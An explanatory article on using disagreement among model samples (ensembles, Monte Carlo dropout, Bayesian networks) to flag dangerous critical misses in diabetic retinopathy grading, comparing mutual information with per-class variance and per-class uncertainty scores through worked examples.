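# Using model disagreement to flag dangerous errors in graded medical image classifiers

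## What is a dangerous grading error, and how can a model signal doubt about it?

A medical image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories. In severity grading, the categories are ordered from no disease to advanced disease, and the grade largely determines what happens to the patient next. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of the glands in a tissue sample. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 by the bony spurs and narrowed joint space on an X-ray.

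Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, is a third case. It affects about 30% of people with diabetes and has the large public image collections that this kind of research needs. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of diabetic retinopathy*, trace the scale that most clinics use to a 2002 meeting in Sydney, where 14 people from 11 countries condensed a research scale of 14 levels into five so that general ophthalmologists and primary care doctors could use it in daily work. The signs below follow Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*.

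| Grade | Name | Signs in the retina |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | None |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the capillaries) only |
| 2 | Moderate | Small haemorrhages, fatty deposits or pale "cotton wool" spots, but no sign of severe disease |
| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, beaded veins in at least two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one |
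| 4 | Proliferative | New blood vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye |

### Why some errors cost more than others

The consequences of a wrong grade depend on what a screening service does with it. *Performance and Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Portugal* gives a schedule in which a patient with no or mild retinopathy returns for another photograph in a year. A patient with moderate or severe disease sees an ophthalmologist within two months, and one with proliferative disease within one month.

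If a classifier labels a severely diseased eye healthy, the patient goes home for a year, during which the disease can progress quickly. Such eyes are among those that delay can harm most. Modern Optometry's *The Four Stages of Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the risk that moderate disease becomes proliferative within a year at 12% to 27%, and HCN's *The four stages of diabetic retinopathy*, a secondary source, gives 52% for severe disease. Estimates vary with the patients and the endpoint. In the cohort that Eye on Optics' *Unravelling DR progression trends* describes, 36.4% of eyes with moderate-to-severe disease worsened by two or more steps on the research scale within five years, compared with 9.6% of all eyes.

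Labelling the same eye moderate is much less harmful. The Portuguese schedule lists both grades in the same row, so the appointment does not change. Under other guidance, the error can still delay follow-up. Modern Optometry recommends seeing moderate patients every six to eight months, while Skyscape's *Diabetic Retinopathy Disease Severity Scale* recommends seeing severe patients every three to four months.

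The opposite mistake, labelling a healthy eye moderate, causes the patient some worry and uses up a clinic appointment. One such error is minor, but healthy eyes are so common in screening that false alarms add up, so a service cannot simply refer everyone. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), the main study of per-grade uncertainty, has a test set of 7,948 retinal photographs, of which 5,584 show no retinopathy. A 10% false-alarm rate among those would produce about 558 needless appointments, more than the 455 photographs of severe or proliferative disease in the whole set.

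To reflect this asymmetry, Toure and Stephens divide the grades into two groups. They first merge the severe and proliferative grades, because both need urgent referral and the severe group alone is too small for reliable estimates. This leaves four grades, numbered 0 to 3. Grades 0 and 1 (no retinopathy and mild disease) are *safe*, meaning they need no prompt treatment or referral, while grades 2 and 3 (moderate disease and the merged grade) are *critical* because they do. A *critical miss* occurs when the model assigns an image of a critical grade to a safe grade.

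The line between safe and critical is partly a convention. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) draw it in the same place in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, citing international guidelines. But Cleland matches the English "pre-proliferative" grade to the international severe grade, one level higher, and the Portuguese mild grade includes haemorrhages and exudates that count as moderate on the international scale. The same output on the same photograph can therefore be a critical miss under one scheme and correct under another.

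A model with good overall accuracy can still make many critical misses. The main network in Toure and Stephens grades 79% of the test images correctly. Yet of the 455 images in the top grade, it labels 128 correctly, 220 as moderate and 107 as healthy. It also labels 548 of the 1,322 moderate images as healthy, which brings the critical misses to 655 of 1,777 critical images, or 37%. Overall accuracy can be high despite these misses because a program that answered "no retinopathy" every time would score 70%.

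### Errors with and without a warning

An ordinary classifier assigns an image a probability for each grade, and these probabilities add up to 1. A high top probability is weak evidence that the answer is right. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) point out in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that the network produces these probabilities for every input, including images quite unlike anything in its training data.

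Bayesian networks and ensembles produce several sets of probabilities for the same image. Each set is a *model sample*. The final prediction is the grade with the highest average probability across the samples. The spread of the samples around each grade's average provides information that a single set cannot.

Suppose the only grades are safe and critical, and five model samples give an eye with severe disease probabilities of 0.10, 0.75, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15 of being critical. The average is 0.37, so the model labels the eye safe, which is a critical miss. But two of the five probabilities are above 0.5, and a rule that sends images with high disagreement to a human reader would catch the error.

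A second severe eye gets 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. This is a *unanimous error*, a wrong grade that nearly all model samples give with high probability. Its numbers look like those of an ordinary healthy eye, so no rule based on disagreement will find it. Band and colleagues describe misses with low uncertainty as particularly dangerous in automated diagnosis, because the image never reaches an expert who could correct the error. When they tested networks on eyes with worse disease than any in the training data, three of the methods gave low uncertainty to many of their wrong answers.

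A second, healthy eye might have samples of 0.05, 0.60, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.10. The average is 0.35, and the label "safe" is correct. The disagreement is about as large as for the first eye, so any threshold that catches the first will probably send this one to a human too. This doesn't harm the patient, but every flag uses some of the reader's limited time.

### Where the several predictions come from

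Three methods supply most of the model samples in this field, and they differ in what they vary from one sample to the next.

A *deep ensemble* varies the whole network. A developer trains the same design several times from different random starting points, and each run produces somewhat different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each network then grades the image once. Five networks need roughly five times as much training and storage as one, and five times as much computation per image. Toure and Stephens reduce this burden by starting all five from one shared backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features, and fine-tuning each separately. However, networks with a common origin are more likely to make the same mistakes.

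*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step, to stop the network from memorising its examples. Developers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, each pass of the same image uses a different subset of units and gives a slightly different answer. The method requires no more computation than usual during training, and it works on networks that already contain dropout. Each answer requires a separate pass, but the passes can be fast. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, ran 100 passes per retinal image in under 200 milliseconds on the graphics cards of the day.

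The amount of randomness in Monte Carlo dropout can be quite different depending on where dropout is applied. Leibig and colleagues apply it after every convolutional layer, so the visual features vary between passes. Toure and Stephens apply it only before the final layer, so all 30 of their passes compute the same features before dropout.

A *variational Bayesian network* replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, typically a bell curve with a centre and a width. Training adjusts these distributions, which together form q, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

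E_q[log p(labels | images, weights)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favors weights that explain the training labels. The second measures how far q has moved from the prior, a starting assumption about the weights, and keeps the widths from shrinking to zero unless the training data support it. To grade an image, the program draws a full set of weights from q, runs the network, and repeats with a new draw. Toure and Stephens use 30 draws.

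The main computational demand here is in training, because giving every weight a centre and a width doubles the number of values to learn. Toure and Stephens reduce this number by writing most of the large weight tables as products of two thin ones. A table of m rows and n columns then takes r(m + n) values instead of m × n, where r is a small number. Band and colleagues report that the standard variational method needed processors with more memory than most of the other methods did, and that computing limits allowed them only one random draw per training step.

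Extra computation does not guarantee a better classifier. On American test images, Band and colleagues measured how well each model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The standard variational network scored 83.3%, an ordinary network without sampling scored 87.4%, and Monte Carlo dropout scored 91.4%.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model can be uncertain for two reasons, which have different remedies. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge. To test it, Band and colleagues trained networks only on images of eyes with moderate disease or less, then showed them images of severe and proliferative disease. Some of the new images contained bleeding into the gel of the eye, which occurs only in advanced disease. The training data contained no such images, so different model samples may extrapolate differently. Adding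 such images to the training data would reduce this uncertainty.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the image or its label, and more images of the same kind do not remove it. Its sources include blurred photographs and eyes on the border between two grades, where specialists differ. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three experienced ophthalmologists graded 1,001 eyes independently, and the majority vote became the reference grade. The protocol was to discard any eye on which all three disagreed. That is reasonable for a clean reference standard, but it also removes some of the hardest eyes from the test.

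Model samples can be used to estimate each kind of uncertainty. If all five samples put the probability of a critical grade near 0.5, each is uncertain on its own, and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If some put it at 0.05 and others at 0.95, each is confident but they disagree, and the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The average can be 0.5 in both cases, so the averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish them. Mutual information, the usual single number for epistemic uncertainty, measures this disagreement, though how cleanly the two estimates separate in practice is disputed.

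### Deferral and how to score it

*Deferral* means sending some images to a human and leaving the rest to the model. *Coverage* is the fraction of images not deferred, so deferring 20% gives 80% coverage.

For retinal photographs graded by deep networks, the idea dates to 2017, when Leibig and colleagues trained networks to separate healthy from diseased eyes. They used the standard deviation across 100 dropout passes as the uncertainty and deferred the images with the highest values. With 20% deferred, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, against about 87% when they deferred the same number at random. The same network's ordinary output, with dropout off, was a poor substitute. For detecting mild disease, using it to defer up to about 30% of images did worse than random deferral. High uncertainty was also associated with a difficulty clinicians would recognise, conflicting labels for a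 patient's two eyes. At one threshold, nearly 20% of deferred images came from such patients, compared with about 8% of retained images.

Accuracy, however, counts a missed case of severe eye disease and a false alarm equally. The *critical miss rate* isolates the dangerous error by measuring the fraction of critical images kept by the model that it assigns to a safe grade. Toure and Stephens call this the critical false negative rate. For example, a set might contain 100 images, 20 of them critical, with a flag that defers the most uncertain images first.

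| Coverage | Critical images kept | Missed | Critical miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 80% | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 3 | 0 | 0% |

At 80% coverage, the flag has sent a human five critical images, including four that the model would have missed. A worse flag can raise the rate. If the 20 deferred images included eight critical ones that the model had graded correctly, 12 critical images would remain, including all six misses, and the rate would rise to 50% although the model had made no new mistake. The measure does not count false alarms or cases of severe disease labelled moderate. It also does not measure whether the human reader grades the deferred images correctly.

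The *area under the selective risk curve* (AUSC) summarizes such a table in one number. It is the area under a plot of the critical miss rate against coverage from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Joining the points above with straight lines, and setting the rate to zero where no images remain, gives an area of about 0.08. Deferring images at random leaves the rate at 30% on average at any coverage, which gives an area of about 0.30, so a flag with a larger area is worse than random deferral.

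Toure and Stephens compute the area from 200 evenly spaced coverage levels. They weight all levels equally, including those where the model keeps only a handful of critical images and a single miss changes the rate a lot. Few clinics would use a classifier that deferred 90% of its images, so they also report the critical miss rate at 80% coverage. The two measures do not always rank the same flag first.

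## What does mutual information measure, and which errors does it hide?

To rank images for deferral, a program has to reduce the model samples for each image to one number. The usual choice is mutual information (MI), which is calculated from entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the grades.

### From entropy to mutual information

If a prediction gives grade k the probability p_k, its entropy is

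H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The sum runs over all grades, and a grade with probability zero adds nothing. The quantity −ln p_k is large for unlikely grades, so it measures surprise. Entropy is the average surprise on learning the true grade, assuming the probabilities are right. A prediction that puts all its probability on one grade has entropy 0. With four grades, the maximum is ln 4, about 1.386, which occurs when each grade has probability 0.25. The unit is the nat. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

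Given S model samples, a program can average them and then take the entropy of the average. If μ_k is the average probability of grade k, this gives H(μ), the total uncertainty. It can also take the entropy of each sample separately and average the S results. That gives the aleatoric part. MI is the difference between the two:

H(μ) = (1/S) Σ_s H(p^(s)) + MI

total = aleatoric + epistemic

So far this only defines MI as a remainder. To see why the remainder measures disagreement, replace the first μ_k in the formula for H(μ) with the average it stands for. The total becomes −(1/S) Σ_s Σ_k p_k^(s) ln μ_k, and subtracting the average sample entropy leaves

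MI = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_k p_k^(s) ln(p_k^(s) / μ_k)

For each model sample, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the average, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. This divergence is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. MI is the average of these divergences, so it is zero when all the samples give the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

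### A score designed for choosing training data

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed this score for a different task, active learning, in which a program chooses which unlabelled examples an expert should label next. A good choice has a label that would rule out many of the parameter settings that still fit the data. Calculating this effect directly requires computing the entropy of the parameters, which is usually intractable, and updating the model separately for every possible label of every candidate example.

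Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. The label would give as much information about the parameters as the parameters would give about the label, so the program only has to compute entropies over labels. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because it picks examples where the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions.

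The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for the two parts come from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. In their account, the average entropy is aleatoric because it would remain even if the right weights were known, while MI is epistemic because it comes from the spread of plausible weights.

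Their experiments used small networks and artificial data. In one, most training points lay in three clusters and the noise varied from place to place. MI was highest in the gaps between clusters, where data were scarce, while total entropy did not pick out the gaps. They also used each score to choose new training data for a model of a simulated two-dimensional system. After 150 rounds, the model's test log-likelihood was 1.18 with MI and 0.57 with total entropy (higher is better). On a problem where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, the two scores performed about equally.

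MI was thus reasonable for its original purpose, which did not involve how harmful different errors are. Houlsby and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that minimise the expected loss from decisions, and describe information-based methods as "agnostic to the decision task at hand". This is an advantage when nobody knows what the model will be used for. A screening service knows how it will use its model, but MI does not account for how much worse a critical miss is than a false alarm.

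Researchers also dispute whether MI measures ignorance at all. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a task with two categories. If the sampled models' probabilities for one category are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing, MI is only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. It reaches 1 bit when half the probabilities are 0 and half are 1, although this excludes every value in between. They conclude that MI measures conflict more than ignorance. In most of their image experiments, MI was low even for models that were trained on few examples and performed poorly.

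Disagreement between models may be a good enough signal for deciding which images to defer to a clinician, as long as the models disagree on images they haven't learned to grade. But some disagreements don't matter to the patient, and the models can also agree on a wrong grade.

### Three images

Both difficulties appear in a small example with grades 0 to 3, where grades 2 and 3 are critical. Each set of four numbers lists the probabilities of grades 0 to 3 in order.

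| Image | Half the model samples | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) |
| B | (0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80) | (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45) |
| C | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |

For image A, the calculation is:

- Total entropy: −2(0.45 ln 0.45) − 2(0.05 ln 0.05) = 1.018 nats
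- Entropy of each sample: −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 2(0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.708 nats
- MI: 1.018 − 0.708 = 0.310 nats

Image B swaps the roles of grades 1 and 3. This only reorders the numbers in each formula, so total entropy, mean sample entropy and MI are again 1.018, 0.708 and 0.310.

A wrong grade is more dangerous for image B than for image A. The samples for image A are split between no disease and mild disease, and the patient's next appointment is the same under either grade. The samples for image B are split between no disease and severe disease, so if the eye is severely diseased and the average is slightly closer to grade 0, the result is a critical miss. A program that ranks images by MI gives A and B the same priority, so if the reader has time for only one, the choice is arbitrary.

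Image C shows an eye whose true grade is 3, but every sample gives grade 0 a probability of 0.97. The entropy is 0.168 nats both before and after averaging, so MI is zero.

MI was originally used to choose training data, which helps to explain this zero. If an expert labelled image A as grade 0, that label would favour the first half of the samples over the second by eight to one, because the first half gave that grade a probability of 0.80 and the second half gave it 0.10. If an expert labelled image C as grade 3, the label would not favour any sample over another, because all of them gave that grade a probability of 0.01. Choosing training data by MI would therefore rank image C last, even though the network is badly wrong about it.

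### Why the scores ignore which grades are involved

Images A and B get the same MI because entropy has no record of which probability belongs to which grade. It adds up one term per grade, and the sum is the same in any order. MI is a difference between entropies, so it is also unchanged if the grades are relabelled in the same way in every sample. (Relabelling them in only some samples would change the average, and with it the MI.)

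The same holds for a simpler score, 1 minus the highest average probability, often called maximum-probability uncertainty. Toure and Stephens illustrate this with the averages (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0). Both score 0.4, although the first splits the probability between two safe grades and the second between a safe grade and a critical one. Entropy is also the same for both. Unlike the maximum-probability score, entropy would rise if the remaining 0.4 were spread over three grades, but it does not depend on which grades receive the probability.

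The samples in the example could be split between any two of the four grades, which gives six possible pairs. Two of the pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3) each fall on one side of the safe–critical boundary, and the other four cross it. The MI is 0.310 for all six.

This property is sensible for categories without an order, such as types of object in a photograph, and Wimmer and colleagues list it among the desirable properties of entropy. For ordered grades, however, it is a weakness. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, show two predictions with the same entropy, one of which puts high probability on both ends of the scale. In credit scoring, such a prediction would describe a customer who is probably either a poor risk or an excellent one, and a wrong guess would cost far more than confusing "poor" with "fair". Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) point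 out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* that the division into aleatoric and epistemic parts has the same problem, because both parts are calculated from entropies.

Real retinal photographs show a similar pattern. Toure and Stephens report their main network's mean MI for several combinations of true grade and label.

| True grade | Label | Images | Mean MI (nats) |
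|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 107 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 2 | 220 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 3 | 128 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0 | 548 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 5,447 | 0.012 |

On average, MI is twice as high for the missed eyes as for healthy eyes that the network graded correctly. But among eyes of the top grade, average MI is about the same whether the network grades them correctly, one grade too low, or as healthy. Judging by these averages, a threshold on MI would do little to separate the dangerous misses from the severe cases that the network found. The values are also less than a tenth of the 0.310 in the worked example, so disagreement on real images is usually much milder than for images A and B. These averages don't show how many of the 107 worst misses have an MI close to zero.

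### Five types of error

The table below applies the three scores to five types of dangerous error. In each case the eye is critical and the network's label is, or could easily be, a safe grade. For all three scores, a higher number means more uncertainty.

| Error type | Example | Entropy | 1 − maximum probability | MI | Could a finer measure of disagreement expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
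| Confusion across the safe–critical boundary | Image B | High (1.018) | High (0.55) | High (0.310) | Yes, by showing which grades the samples disagree about |
| Confusion of distant grades | Samples split between 0 and 3, not 1 and 2 | High (1.018) | High (0.55) | High (0.310) | Yes, by counting how far apart the grades are |
| Doubt about a rare grade | Half the samples give grade 3 a probability of 0.01, half give it 0.11 | Low (0.338) | Low (0.08) | Low (0.026) | Yes, by allowing for the grade's low average probability |
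| Shared ambiguity | Every sample is (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45) | High (1.018) | High (0.55) | Zero | No, but entropy and maximum probability flag it |
| Unanimous error | Image C | Low (0.168) | Low (0.03) | Zero | No |

**Confusion across the boundary.** All three scores are high, because the samples conflict and their average is far from certain. An image like B will therefore reach a human if the service can defer every image with a high score. If it can defer only some of them, harmless images like A may be deferred instead. The samples contain the information needed to tell the two apart, since the probabilities that vary belong to grades 0 and 1 in image A and to grades 0 and 3 in image B. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores for single categories for this reason, and a main use is medical decisions in which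 some errors are more serious than others.

**Confusion of distant grades.** Disagreements that cross the boundary can differ in how serious they are. Samples split between grades 1 and 2 may reflect a borderline case, in which the eye has slightly more or less than mild disease. Samples split between grades 0 and 3 leave open whether the eye is healthy or needs urgent referral. Both splits have an MI of 0.310, but a score that accounts for the distance between grades would rank the wider split higher.

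**Doubt about a rare grade.** In this example, half the samples give the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the other half give (0.87, 0.01, 0.01, 0.11), so the label is grade 0 with an average probability of 0.92. The second half give severe disease eleven times the probability that the first half do, which could be reason enough for a clinician to look again. Yet MI is only 0.026, a twelfth of its value for the harmless image A.

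The cause is the low average probability of grade 3, which is 0.06 here. Toure and Stephens report about the same average for the top grade in their data. They note that MI is exactly the sum of one term per grade, and that a grade's term shrinks to zero as its average probability does. The term cannot exceed −μ_k ln μ_k, however strongly the samples disagree. That limit is 0.169 nats for a grade with an average of 0.06 and 0.359 for one with an average of 0.45. Severe disease is uncommon in screening, so a network will often give it a low average probability, and disagreement about the grade that matters most then adds little to MI. Unlike the two types of confusion above, this error may go unflagged even when the reader has time to spare.

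**Shared ambiguity.** The average prediction is the same as for image B, so entropy and maximum probability are also the same. But every sample matches the average, so MI is zero. A service that deferred images by MI alone would not defer this one, and a tiny difference in the average probabilities would decide between "healthy" and "severe". Dividing MI among the grades does not help, because each grade's share is also zero. The average prediction does show the risk, since it gives the two critical grades a combined probability of 0.50.

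**Unanimous error.** For image C, all three scores are close to their minimum, and the critical grades have a combined probability of only 0.02. Any ranking based on these scores would place image C last, or tied for last, among the table's examples in the order for deferral.

### When there is no disagreement to measure

A better formula for disagreement would not flag image C either. Sale and colleagues say that one basic requirement for a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that it equals zero exactly when all the model samples coincide. MI meets this requirement, and any replacement that also meets it would be zero for image C.

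Networks sometimes appear unanimous only because too few were sampled. Suppose that one in twenty of the networks a method could produce would grade an eye as severe. If the draws are independent, an ensemble of five has a 77% chance of containing no such network, and a set of 30 draws has a 21% chance. Wimmer and colleagues warn that ensembles of five to ten networks, the usual size, will miss some of the less common predictions, and that this particularly affects the epistemic estimate. Drawing more samples would reveal the disagreement where it exists.

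The networks may often not disagree about an error, because they share the same fault. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain this by dividing a model's expected error into three parts: noise in the data, variance (how much trained models differ from each other) and bias (how far their average is from the truth). Model samples provide information about variance but not about bias, because measuring bias requires knowing the right answer.

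Their demonstration uses an ensemble that predicts a number instead of a grade. The true curve oscillates steeply in one region, where the data have almost no noise. All the networks failed to fit the curve there in similar ways, so their disagreement was low even though they were wrong. The error instead raised the aleatoric estimate, which was much too high for such clean data. The error in Image C is harder to detect because its aleatoric estimate is low as well.

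An ordinary deep ensemble also leaves out part of the variance. Its members all learn from the same data, so they do not show how the prediction would change with a different training set. Jiménez and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten networks underestimated the variation in a reference built from 20 separately drawn datasets, with ten random starts on each. In retinal screening, the training photographs could lack a rare sign of disease, and nothing in the networks' training would then make them disagree about it.

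*Can we trust our models* (2026) proves that if a model that produces a distribution over predictions meets the paper's condition for calibrated epistemic uncertainty, the spread of that distribution cannot encode bias. The paper is more optimistic than Jiménez and colleagues, and argues that such models can still be trusted locally when the condition holds. That is hard for a grading service to establish, because a low spread alone does not show that the condition holds.

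Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical work as lower bounds, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. In a screening service, specialists would grade a sample of the images that the model keeps, including some with an MI near zero. They would catch image C only if it were in that sample.

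## How can the uncertainty be assigned to individual grades?

A program can score how much the model samples disagree about each grade, then defer images based only on the scores for the critical grades. Researchers have proposed several scoring formulas, which differ mainly in how they treat grades with a low average probability. Severe disease is usually one of these grades.

### Variance, one grade at a time

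Sale and colleagues turn a task with four grades into four yes-or-no questions: is the image grade 0 or not, is it grade 1 or not, and so on. If a model sample gives "yes" a probability p, the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) has variance p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. Let μ be the average of p over the model samples. The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, then splits the variance of the outcome into two parts:

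μ(1 − μ) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

total = aleatoric + epistemic

Suppose four model samples give severe disease probabilities of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.18. The average is 0.06, so the total uncertainty for that grade is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Of this, 0.0516 is aleatoric and 0.0048, the per-class variance, is epistemic.

Sale and colleagues explain the split in terms of prediction error. Suppose a forecaster must give one probability for severe disease and is penalized by the squared difference between that number and the outcome. The best choice is 0.06, with an expected penalty of 0.0564. If the forecaster could first learn which of the four sampled probabilities was right, the expected penalty would fall to 0.0516. The difference, 0.0048, is the per-class variance, which measures how much of the expected penalty comes from not knowing which sample is right.

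For example, one ensemble was trained on PET and CT scans from 1,014 patients, about half of whom had lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer. For one scan with several tumours, both kinds of uncertainty were high for lung cancer and lymphoma, but epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma. A hospital could therefore have a doctor label more examples of lung cancer and lymphoma. A single score covering all three cancers would not have shown that melanoma could be left out.

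Per-class variance also distinguishes images A and B. They have the same MI, but only image B's samples are split between a safe grade and a critical one. For image A, the variance is 0.1225 for each of grades 0 and 1 and zero for grades 2 and 3. For image B, it is 0.1225 for each of grades 0 and 3. Adding the variances for all four grades gives 0.245 for both images, so the total doesn't distinguish them. Adding only those for the critical grades gives 0 for image A and 0.1225 for image B.

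However, variance can understate conflict about rare grades because its maximum is lower for them. Since p(1 − p) is never negative, neither is the aleatoric part of the identity, so the variance of p cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). This maximum is 0.25 at an average of 0.5 but only 0.056 at an average of 0.06. A grade reaches its maximum when every sample gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is the greatest conflict possible. Even then, a severe grade with an average of 0.06 would score less than half of what image B scores.

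Toure and Stephens call this effect boundary suppression. A service that deferred images by the variance of the critical grades would mostly pick images where those grades already had a sizeable average probability. The model labels many such images critical anyway, so those are not at risk of a critical miss. Toure and Stephens also cite a 2021 comparison by Camarasa and colleagues on carotid artery scans, in which per-class variance tracked errors less well than entropy-based scores did.

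### Dividing by the average

Toure and Stephens derive a different score from MI itself. They approximate the entropy of each sample, so the subtraction that defines MI leaves one simple term per grade.

The tool is a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Grade k contributes −p_k ln p_k to the entropy. This function has slope −1 − ln p_k and second derivative −1/p_k. For a sample p close to the average μ, the expansion up to the second order is

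H(p) ≈ H(μ) − Σ_k (1 + ln μ_k)(p_k − μ_k) − ½ Σ_k (p_k − μ_k)² / μ_k

An expansion in several variables normally also contains products such as (p_0 − μ_0)(p_3 − μ_3). Their coefficients come from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Each term of the entropy involves only one grade, so these entries are zero and the products disappear. Otherwise, part of the result would belong to pairs of grades and could not be assigned to either grade alone.

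The next step is to average over the samples. The deviations p_k − μ_k average to zero, which removes the slope term. The squared deviations average to the per-class variance, σ_k². This leaves

average entropy of the samples ≈ H(μ) − Σ_k σ_k² / (2μ_k)

and therefore

MI ≈ Σ_k σ_k² / (2μ_k)

The *per-class share* is the part that belongs to grade k:

C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

For the severe grade with samples of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.18, the share is 0.0048 / 0.12 = 0.040. If the samples were 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.62, the variance would still be 0.0048, but the average would be 0.5 and the share only 0.0048. Dividing by μ reflects a real difference, because one sample gives severe disease nine times the probability that the others do in the first case, but only about a third more in the second.

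To rank images, Toure and Stephens use either the largest share among the critical grades or the sum of those shares. Both scores are 0 for image A and 0.136 for image B. C_k can be at most (1 − μ_k)/2, which approaches one half for rare grades, so total conflict about a grade with an average probability of 0.06 would give it a share of 0.47, well above image B's score.

Published numbers can differ because Toure and Stephens divide the sum of squared deviations by S − 1, where S is the number of samples, instead of by S. For the four samples above, this would raise the share from 0.040 to 0.053. The increase is 3% with 30 draws and 25% with five ensemble members. Dividing by S − 1 scales the shares by the same factor for every image, so it does not change which images the program defers first, but it makes the match with MI less close.

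### Two exact alternatives

One alternative is the exact term that grade k contributes to MI:

M_k = (1/S) Σ_s p_k^(s) ln(p_k^(s) / μ_k)

Computing it takes no more model samples than computing C_k.

Another option, *one-versus-rest MI*, applies the ordinary MI formula to the yes-or-no question "is this grade k?". Sale and colleagues' method produces this measure when it scores forecasts with a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one. It equals M_k plus the same expression for the answer "no", so the values for all the grades add up to more than MI. For image A, they total 0.551, while MI is 0.310. The measure also merges all the other grades into one, so it cannot show which of them is the likely alternative to grade k.

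The table compares the four scores for a single grade. Every probability in the last row is a tenth of its value in the first row.

| Probabilities in four samples | Average | Variance | C_k | M_k | One-versus-rest MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.0048 | 0.0400 | 0.0330 | 0.0356 |
| 0.46, 0.46, 0.46, 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 0.0046 | 0.0097 |
| 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.00005 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

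Variance is the same in the first two rows. The other three scores are higher for the rare grade, by a factor of about eight for C_k, seven for M_k and four for one-versus-rest MI.

Toure and Stephens prefer C_k to the exact term because M_k shrinks to zero as a grade becomes rarer, whereas the ceiling on C_k does not. The last row shows that this advantage is limited. When all the probabilities fall tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold, but C_k falls only tenfold because it divides the variance by μ. M_k also falls tenfold. A grade with a very low average probability can therefore still have a very low share, even if one sample gives it nine times the probability that the others do.

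C_k and M_k differ substantially only when a few samples are far more confident about the grade than the rest. In the extreme case of samples at 0 and 1 with an average of 0.06, C_k is 0.47 and M_k is 0.17, so C_k is almost three times the grade's exact contribution to MI. This overestimate may be desirable in a flag for missed disease, since a few confident votes for severe disease are a good reason to look again. But C_k would then have to be justified by catching more misses, not by approximating MI. Toure and Stephens did not include M_k for the critical grades among the ten deferral scores they compared, so their experiments do not show whether C_k outperforms M_k.

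### Checking the approximation

The derivation of C_k drops everything beyond the second order, which is safe only if the samples lie close to their average. To find images where it is not, Toure and Stephens compare C_k with the first term that the expansion leaves out. That term depends on the third central moment, the average of (p_k − μ_k)³, which measures how lopsided the samples are. The *skewness ratio* is

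|third central moment| / (3 × μ_k × σ_k²)

They treat C_k as reliable when the ratio is below 0.3 and describe this cutoff as a practical tolerance that may need to change with the task.

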